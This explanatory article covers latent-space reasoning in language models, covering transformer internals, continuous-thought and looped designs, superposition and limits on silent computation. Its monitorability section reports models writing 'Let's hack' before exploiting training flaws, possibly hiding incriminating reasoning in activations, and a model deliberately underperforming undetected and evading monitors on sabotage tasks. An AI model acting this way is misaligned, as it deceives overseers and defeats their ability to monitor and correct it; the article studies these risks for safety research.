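# Latent-space reasoning in language models and why its internal steps are hard to read

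## What latent space is and what it means to reason in it

Latent reasoning, or latent-space reasoning, is multi-step computation that a language model does in its internal numbers without writing the steps as text. Every large language model does some of it. A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and only then converts the result back into words. Since about 2022, developers have also had models write out some reasoning before they answer, and reading that text has become one of the main ways to check what a model is doing. It is unclear how much of the reasoning the text leaves out, and whether anyone can recover the rest from the numbers.

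### How a transformer produces the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Each token has an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learned during training. The model looks up the embedding of each token in its input, and from then on it works only with vectors.

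The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

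Each layer has two parts, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and attention. The MLP is a small conventional network, which *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes as processing information within a position. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of information from those positions, and adds it to the current position's stream. In models that generate text, attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the tenth token can draw on the first nine, but they can't draw on the tenth.

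After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W, the unembedding. The product contains one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In the notation of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the probability of the next token given the t tokens so far is

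$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The software then draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred forward passes.

### Activations, latent space and features

An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer and one token position. A layer's latent space is the space of all possible activations at that layer. If the vector has 4,096 entries, each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A 96-layer model computes about 96,000 of these points for a thousand-token prompt before it produces the first word of its answer.

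The term "latent space" has an older use that can mislead here. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input, such as a photograph, through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild the input from the result. Its latent space is that middle layer, which is deliberately small. Similar inputs tend to land near each other in it, and a person can sometimes find an axis that controls a feature such as the tilt of a face. A language model has a latent space at every layer, but none of them is a small summary like this. Each token starts as an index into the vocabulary, and the embedding expands it into thousands of numbers. Training rewards good prediction of the next token and does nothing in particular to align those numbers with concepts people have words for.

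Researchers look for features in latent space, which are properties or concepts that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or a city being in Texas. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space, and that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A direction generally combines many of the activation's numbers, so someone who looks at only one of them will learn very little about a concept, even if the model represents it well.

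### A step with nowhere to sit in the text

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ask Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". Neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas, yet a person would have to think of Texas to answer the question.

Suppose the prompt reads "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model can't look up the state until it reaches the token "Dallas", so the earliest place it can represent Texas is the residual stream at that position, after some layer has added what the model learned about the city in training. An attention head in a higher layer can then copy this information to the position of the last word, "is", whose final activation determines the next token. There, a still higher layer has to combine "capital of" with "Texas"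 and add a vector that the unembedding maps to a high score for "Austin". Alternatively, the head could copy "Dallas" itself, and a later layer at the final position could look up Texas. Either way, the model must represent Texas at a lower layer than the one that produces Austin, and it must complete all these steps before it emits a single token.

A third possibility is that the model answers without using Texas as an intermediate step. Dallas, Austin and the word "capital" often appear together in text, so a model could have memorised the whole association. The correct answer alone doesn't show whether it did. Lindsey and colleagues report that they could both see and manipulate an internal "Texas" step in this model, which is the kind of evidence needed to tell the two cases apart.

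Two lookups make a short chain. In a longer chain, each step needs the result of the previous step, so it has to happen in a higher layer, and a long enough chain needs more layers than the model has.

### Two senses of latent reasoning

In its older sense, latent reasoning is the hidden computation inside an ordinary transformer, as when a model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas without writing "Texas". Hao and colleagues note that previous work mostly used the term this way. The newer sense covers models designed to carry reasoning from step to step without text. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such designs, defines its subject as a reasoning trace in a non-verbal, high-dimensional space, where each step is a vector or a transformation of the model's internal state.

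The difference is in which way information can travel. In an ordinary transformer, it moves up through the layers and forward along the text, but never down. An activation at layer 40 can affect higher layers at its own position and, through attention, at later ones. It can affect layer 1 only by influencing which token the model emits, since that token's embedding enters at the bottom of the next pass. This is why it helps a model to write its reasoning out. The written steps, its chain of thought (CoT), let it start again from the first layer with an intermediate result. Designs for latent reasoning in the newer sense add a route back to lower layers that bypasses the words.

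A continuous-thought model feeds its own activation back as the next input in place of a written token. Write e(x) for the embedding of token x. An ordinary model's input at position t is the embedding of the token there, whereas the input of a continuous-thought model is the final activation from the position before:

$$\text{input}_t = h_{t-1}\quad\text{in place of}\quad \text{input}_t = e(x_t)$$

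Hao and colleagues built the best-known example, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"). One special token makes the model start feeding its activations back instead of producing words, and another returns it to producing words. They argue that most words in a written chain of thought only keep the prose fluent, while a few require hard planning, yet a standard model uses nearly the same computation on each. A second design, CODI, also feeds activations back. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as a student model that learns to match, at certain steps, the activations of a teacher that reasons in text.

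A looped model, or recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. If f is the block and z₀ the activation that enters it, then after r rounds the model holds

$$z_r=\underbrace{f(f(\cdots f}_{r\ \text{times}}(z_0)\cdots))$$

Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, explain why looping a block of layers is attractive. A standard transformer puts every input through the same number of layers, whether the task is to add 2 and 2 or to solve a 30-by-30 maze, and adding layers increases the computation for every input. With a loop, one can increase the depth by running the same block more times. For example, a model with four layers before the block, eight inside it and four after stores sixteen layers, but an activation passes through forty-eight if the block runs five times.

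Chen and colleagues use this distinction to sort the field into "horizontal" designs, which add latent steps along the sequence of tokens, and "vertical" ones, which add them through the layers. Continuous thoughts replace text that a reader could otherwise have read. A looped model can still write a full chain of thought, but it does more computation between one word and the next. Press accounts have sometimes blurred this difference. Kahn (2026) overstated it in the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, writing that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka pointed out in the same month that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress written reasoning. He grants that a model with more rounds may need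 to write fewer intermediate steps, but adds that a larger ordinary model would have the same effect.

### Why it matters whether the steps are readable

A person or a monitoring model can read a chain of thought, but an activation is a few thousand numbers with no labels to show what they mean. In July 2025, some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere explained why this matters for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They start from the premise that the gravest harms an AI system could do, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning. In a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point, because text is the only way back from the later layers to the earlier ones. Models also learn from human writing, so by default they use words roughly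 as people do. If all of this holds, a monitor that reads the text has a fair chance of catching a dangerous plan, because the model cannot form the plan without writing some of it down.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to reason in text. On easier tasks, models don't need to write out their reasoning but often do anyway, which has helped monitors. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training setup. This propensity is less reliable than necessity because it could fade, for instance if training penalises long chains of thought or if a model detects that its reasoning is being read. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on each.

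Korbak and colleagues also say that the text is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. A hard enough task forces some reasoning into the text, but not necessarily the relevant part. A model could write harmless-looking steps while carrying out the incriminating ones in its activations, or it could in principle give its words private meanings. They leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more in their activations. Latent-reasoning architectures threaten the core of the argument because they provide a second route, besides the written text, for passing information back to the early layers. A model with such an architecture might not need to put any of its reasoning into words.

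"Neuralese" is the popular word for intermediate reasoning that a model passes to itself as activations instead of writing it in words. The term goes back at least to *Translating Neuralese* (2017), which used it for the vector messages that cooperating artificial agents learn to send each other. The paper proposed translating a message by finding the English string that would induce the same belief in a listener. People now use the term loosely. The forum essay *What is neuralese?* restricts it to the step that loops a model's output back to its input, while Kahn applies it to whatever comes out of a looped block.

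The argument was hypothetical until September 2026, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Several safety researchers reacted with alarm. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*), replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. *What is neuralese?* says, however, that outsiders had no direct evidence for Pachocki's figure, and that the number of rounds may be a setting that OpenAI could raise later.

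The chain of thought has become a less dependable guide to the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it also evaded the monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text and took this to mean that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the 2025 argument well. These results don't show that the architecture caused the decline, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture. But OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques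 beyond reading the chain of thought, and those techniques have to work on activations or behaviour.

The right technique depends on the question. Mathematical analysis can establish how many dependent steps a given design could compute before it must write something, and whether its activations determine which features it has learned, but not what a particular model does with its capacity. Behavioural tests that require the model to answer at once, with no written reasoning, measure what it can solve silently, but an answer such as "Austin" doesn't show how the model reached it. To find out what information an activation contains, researchers read it directly, using small classifiers, the model's own unembedding, learned dictionaries of features or a second language model that describes the activation in words. A model may hold information that it never uses, so finding out what caused an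 answer requires changing the activation in the middle of a run and watching the output. Continuous-thought and looped models let researchers test how well these methods still work when the reasoning is not written as text. The best checks on whether a reading is correct are audits and experiments in which somebody planted the answer beforehand.

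## Mathematical reasons why learned features cannot be observed directly

Anyone with a model's weights can run it and print every activation, but for several separate mathematical reasons, nobody can work out from the numbers alone which features they encode.

### Neurons respond to unrelated things

Many neurons in large language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. A neuron here is one coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer, where the network applies a non-linear function to each number separately. If each neuron responded to only one concept, such as French text or cities in Texas, a researcher could label the neurons one at a time. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), some neurons work like this, especially in image models, where certain neurons detect curves. Such neurons seem to be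 rare in large language models.

The forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation to 2013, when researchers found that individual neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. A 2020 study of a small language model found that each neuron fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. If a neuron fires for both legal citations and recipes, a reader can't tell from a high value which of them is present.

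Some researchers are more optimistic about neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. For questions like the one about Dallas, they found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and they could change the answer by adjusting those neurons. A few neurons can therefore do most of the computation for a given task, but they may mean something different in other text, so a researcher still can't label them once and rely on the labels everywhere.

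### The residual stream has no built-in axes

Unlike MLP neurons, which the network treats separately, the coordinates of the residual stream are not even natural units. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the model's output unchanged.

The proof is short. Let x be the residual stream at one position. Each attention or MLP block updates it as follows:

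$$x \leftarrow x + B\,\sigma\big(A\,\mathrm{norm}(x)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, the matrix A takes input from the stream, σ stands for whatever the block does in the middle, and the matrix B puts the result back. Let R be a rotation matrix. Then Rx has the same length as x, and multiplying by the transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation, so RᵀR is the identity. Now change every embedding e, every A and B, and the unembedding W:

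$$e \to Re,\qquad A \to AR^{\top},\qquad B \to RB,\qquad W \to WR^{\top}$$

The new model starts with Re where the old one had e. Suppose that at some depth it holds Rx where the old one holds x. If the normalisation depends only on the vector's length, then norm(Rx) = R norm(x), and the block's input is

$$AR^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(Rx)=AR^{\top}R\,\mathrm{norm}(x)=A\,\mathrm{norm}(x)$$

This is what the old block received, so σ returns the same u in both models. The new stream becomes Rx + RBu = R(x + Bu), which is again the old stream rotated. The same argument applies at every layer, and at the end WRᵀRh = Wh, so every token gets the same score as before. *ARO* (2026) points out that this works only if the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding share the same R.

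For example, in a two-dimensional stream, the activation (1, 0) might mean that a feature is present. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes this activation to about (0.71, 0.71). A row of A that was (1, 0) changes in the same way, so its dot product with the activation is still 1. The feature was in the first coordinate alone, but is now split between both. No prompt could distinguish the two models, and other rotations give infinitely many more equivalent models.

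The condition on normalisation matters because some methods don't meet it. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, a quantity that depends only on the vector's length. An older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation changes the result. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model. They also move into those matrices any learned scales that the normalisation applies to individual coordinates.

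The theorem is about what a model computes, but training could still favour some axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found evidence that it does. Rotating a trained model with 200 million parameters barely changed its performance. But before the rotation, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values, which would be unexpected if the axes were arbitrary. They suspected the cause was Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates. Later experiments support this. The forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the effect disappears when a small model trains with a simpler algorithm, and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that running Adam's calculations in rotated coordinates effectively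 eliminated the extreme values.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models to find out whether the original axes also carry meaning. For each coordinate of one model, they found the best-matching coordinate in another and measured the correlation between the two on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in every pair of models. Similar gaps appeared when they matched coordinates to linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. However, the best rotation they could find always matched better than the original axes, by a wide margin for linguistic properties. A trained model's coordinates are therefore not completely arbitrary, but most of the structure doesn't line up with them.

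### Superposition stores more features than dimensions

Even with the best possible rotation, a space of d dimensions has only d axes. Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks represent more features than this by letting the features' directions overlap, which they call superposition. (Research on continuous-thought models also uses the word for several options held in one vector, which is a different idea.)

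They demonstrated it with a toy model that compresses n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them. The input x is a list of n artificial features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. With W now standing for the toy model's weight matrix and not the unembedding, the model computes

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

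Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The vector h is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To recover feature i, the model takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, adds a learned offset bᵢ, and applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the experimenters marked as important.

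The number of features the model stored depended on sparsity. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the model gave the two most important features an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

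When features overlap, an active feature j adds wᵢ·wⱼ times its strength to the reading of feature i, an error Elhage and colleagues call interference. Without the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of storing extra features. With the ReLU, negative interference does no harm as long as only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the false readings to zero.

One can check this by hand with three features in a plane. Give them unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

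$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two is −1/2. Let each feature be either on (1) or off (0), and set b to zero.

| Features on | Activation h | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
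| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is on, the model recovers it perfectly. When two are on, each seems to be present at half strength. When all three are on, their vectors cancel out and h is zero, as it is when none is on, so no method can use h to tell these two cases apart.

This matters more when the features often occur together. If each is on half the time, independently of the others, then two or three are on in four-sevenths of the cases where at least one is on, and the model gets those cases wrong. If each is on 1% of the time, the share falls to about one in a hundred. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse. The toy model has learned the three directions, but a researcher who looks at h doesn't know them, and so can't tell whether (0.5, 0.87) is a mixture of two features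 or a single feature with its own direction.

In a plane, three directions already interfere heavily, but there is far more room in high-dimensional spaces. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. The probability that its size exceeds a limit ε is at most

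$$2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

N vectors form about N²/2 pairs. Adding up this probability over all the pairs shows that some set of N vectors stays within the limit as long as N is below

$$e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions. It can hold at least about 28,000 directions if their pairwise dot products only have to be below 0.1 in size, and at least about 6 × 10¹⁷ if the limit is 0.2.

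These small overlaps add up. If a hundred unrelated features are on at full strength, their combined interference with another feature is typically about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. That much interference is tolerable when a rough reading is enough, but the interference from thousands of active features is not. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) found that the number of features a layer can hold in a form later layers can recover can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the recovery is purely linear.

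Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron, but polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but a rotation would separate the features completely. Real models may have both superposition and rotated features. The main practical response is the sparse autoencoder, which searches for a large set of overlapping directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

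### Several explanations can fit one network

Researchers searching for features also need a way to tell whether they have found the right ones. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Similarly, a network's features are identifiable if only one set of features is compatible with the evidence about the network.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about both the model and the data, no method can guarantee that a network trained on unlabelled data will devote a separate coordinate to each independent factor behind the data. Such factors might include an object's size or colour.

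Suppose, as a simple case, that two independent factors follow the same bell curve. A scatter plot of them is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. After a 45-degree rotation, the new coordinates are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each combines both original factors. If one network produces images from the original factors, a second network can take the new coordinates, undo the rotation and produce the same images. Without labels, one therefore cannot tell which pair of factors is the real one, however much data one has.

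Sparsity can resolve this. If both factors are usually zero, most points lie on one axis or the other, and the scatter plot looks like a cross. A rotation by 45 degrees visibly tilts it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the general case. If an activation is h = Wx, then for any invertible matrix B it is also

$$h=(WB)(B^{-1}x)$$

so WB is an equally good set of directions. A penalty that favours sparse readings rules out most choices of B and leaves only those that reorder the features or flip their signs. Yao and colleagues caution that such constraints generally reduce the ambiguity without eliminating it. The assumption can also be wrong. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the sparsest description may merge them even though the model represents them separately.

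Besides using unlabelled data, researchers can inspect a language model's weights and change its activations, but even this may not be enough to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute XOR, for instance by checking that at least one input is on but not both, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the computation by itself.

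The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average as a set of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing a value had exactly the effect that one of them predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Selecting the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

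The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn up to four tasks at once. Language models are much larger and also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict how the problem scales. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes a related weakness in methods used on larger networks, where the circuit found can change substantially if researchers replace the test examples with equivalent ones.

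Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, obtained a more general result about tests that match a network to an algorithm. Such a test needs a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. To check the map, a researcher takes the part of an activation that supposedly holds a variable, replaces it with the same part from a run on a different input, and sees whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then any algorithm for a task will pass this test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that

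- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the algorithm's steps can be put in an order that fits the network's layers.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this is also a practical problem. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, and the model has to continue with "Juana". Using a sufficiently flexible map, the researchers got a perfect score when matching an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The map itself could do the computation. When they allowed only linear maps, the score came close to perfect only late in training, after the model had learned the task. A good score with a linear map is therefore informative, but only if the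 model represents the relevant features linearly.

### Evidence that features are straight directions, and exceptions

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a network represents features as directions in its latent space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature the network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. A theoretical reason to expect linear features is that each block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem showing that, under specific conditions, if two models assign the same probabilities to text, such linear properties hold either in both or in neither.

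There is plenty of evidence for the weak form. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, the truth of a statement, and the latitude and longitude of places, and in several cases adding such a direction to an activation changes the output as expected. They also found a linear representation of the board in a model that had learned Othello from lists of moves. From the model's activations, a linear classifier could tell with 99% accuracy whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier tests had missed this because they classified pieces as black or white. Their accuracy was only 62–75%, which made the representation look non-linear.

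Even for a linear feature, the direction that adds it to an activation may differ from the best direction for detecting it. Suppose one feature points along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). A dot product with (1, 0) gives 1 for the first feature but also 0.6 for the second. A dot product with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Yao and colleagues therefore regard the hypothesis as a family of claims, and they object to treating directions found in different ways as interchangeable.

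The strong form has clear counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. A circle suits a concept that repeats. If each day is one-seventh of a turn from the last, a two-sevenths turn from Saturday leads to Monday. On a straight line, two neighbouring days would have to sit at opposite ends. The paper also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles when they calculate with days and months. According to Lee and colleagues, others have found that models represent numbers as a spiral, and that small recurrent networks can encode a token's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction.

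How damaging these cases are depends on what "linear" means. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so a linear map can still extract a circular feature by projecting onto two dimensions instead of one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a large pretrained language model computing with a truly non-linear feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the strong form is almost certainly false for transformers, but that single directions are a useful approximation for many features.

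A curved shape can also mislead. The 2024 work on weekdays reported that the circle represents time continuously, so a point between Monday and Tuesday would stand for a time between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps and found that the model's behaviour barely changed near each day, then switched quickly to the next. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees. An irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while pushing it in a different direction changed the hour by one to two. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle, so anyone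 who drew a smooth curve through them would attribute meaning to points the model doesn't use.

Lee and colleagues argue that one can't test the hypothesis in general, because a supporter of the weak form can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the linear features. They propose testing it for one feature at a time, in a specific model, layer and dataset, and asking separately whether a linear map can recover the feature and whether the model uses it. By their count, 447 new papers used the term in 2025, and many works in the literature they reviewed assumed the hypothesis without testing it to justify a linear method.

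### What this leaves open about large models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their toy model's results would generalise to real networks, and that its pentagons and triangles might be partly specific to it. In later theoretical work on the model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes one regime in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, and another in which it stores them all. Nobody can yet determine which regime a large language model is in. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that measuring superposition exactly requires a list of the features the network has learned, which exists for a toy model because the experimenters defined the features themselves.

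According to Lee and colleagues, the main proofs that training produces linear features apply only to the last layer, just before the unembedding. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and several of the known non-linear ones in the last. Researchers don't know the reason for this mismatch, or why a model represents some features linearly and not others. For example, models tend to have a linear map from a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive. Countries and their capitals appear together more often in training text, but it isn't known whether that causes the difference.

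## Theoretical limits on how much a model can compute without writing

We can put an upper limit on what a model could do with its features by counting the steps it can run, even if we can't identify any of the features. If each layer counts as one step, a forward pass through L layers can contain a chain of at most L dependent steps. Each written token extends the chain by up to another L steps, because the next pass starts again from the first layer. A model that writes n tokens before its answer can therefore carry out a chain of about nL steps, but the chain has to pass through a written token every L steps.

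### A task that outgrows any fixed number of layers

Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row with a ball under one of them, then lists swaps such as "swap the first and fourth cups". The model has to say where the ball ends up. The obvious method is to follow the ball through each swap in order. With this method, a thousand swaps take a thousand steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

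A model could do this faster by combining each pair of successive swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, working on all the pairs at the same time. A thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. Doubling the list adds only one round, but a long enough list will still need more rounds than the model has layers. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap needs only one lookup per token, however long the list is.

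To find out whether a better method could avoid this limit, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows only polynomially with the length of the input, using gates that can count how many of their inputs are on. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about such transformers are consistent with this bound.

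The cup game is a finite-state machine, a system with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads each symbol. Simulating these machines is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, which allows a circuit's depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and five cups are enough to make the game that hard. Complexity theorists generally assume that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can play the game correctly at every length, even with ideal weights.

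Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more: problems that a computer can solve with a memory of about log n |
| About n | Every finite-state machine, and possibly some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

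They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. They proved the positive results by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way the head moved. To read the symbol under the head, the model adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, then attends to the last step at which the head was there. This construction requires an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the normalisation, but the upper limits hold without either.

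Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that a constant-size transformer can solve two mathematical tasks by writing out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. Merrill and Sabharwal note that one of the paper's results concerns a modular arithmetic problem that transformers probably can't solve without the written steps. Some problems also seem to be inherently serial, meaning that no shortcut avoids working through their steps in order. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a proof by Li and colleagues that chain of thought lets a constant-depth transformer solve such problems, which would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

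### How loops and continuous thoughts could replace writing

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model can simulate T steps of chain of thought with T loops. They point out that writing a chain of thought is already a loop, since it runs the whole model once for each token. A looped model can do the same internally if it has spare positions to use as a scratchpad. Roughly, each loop computes what would have been the next token and stores it in a spare position for later loops. A loop can also update many positions at once, so a looped model may need fewer loops than the chain of thought has tokens.

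Saunshi and colleagues also trained small models to add 32 three-digit numbers without intermediate steps. The task required depth but hardly any additional weights. A single layer got none of the sums right when it ran once and 99.6% right when it ran twelve times, almost as many as a model with twelve separate layers.

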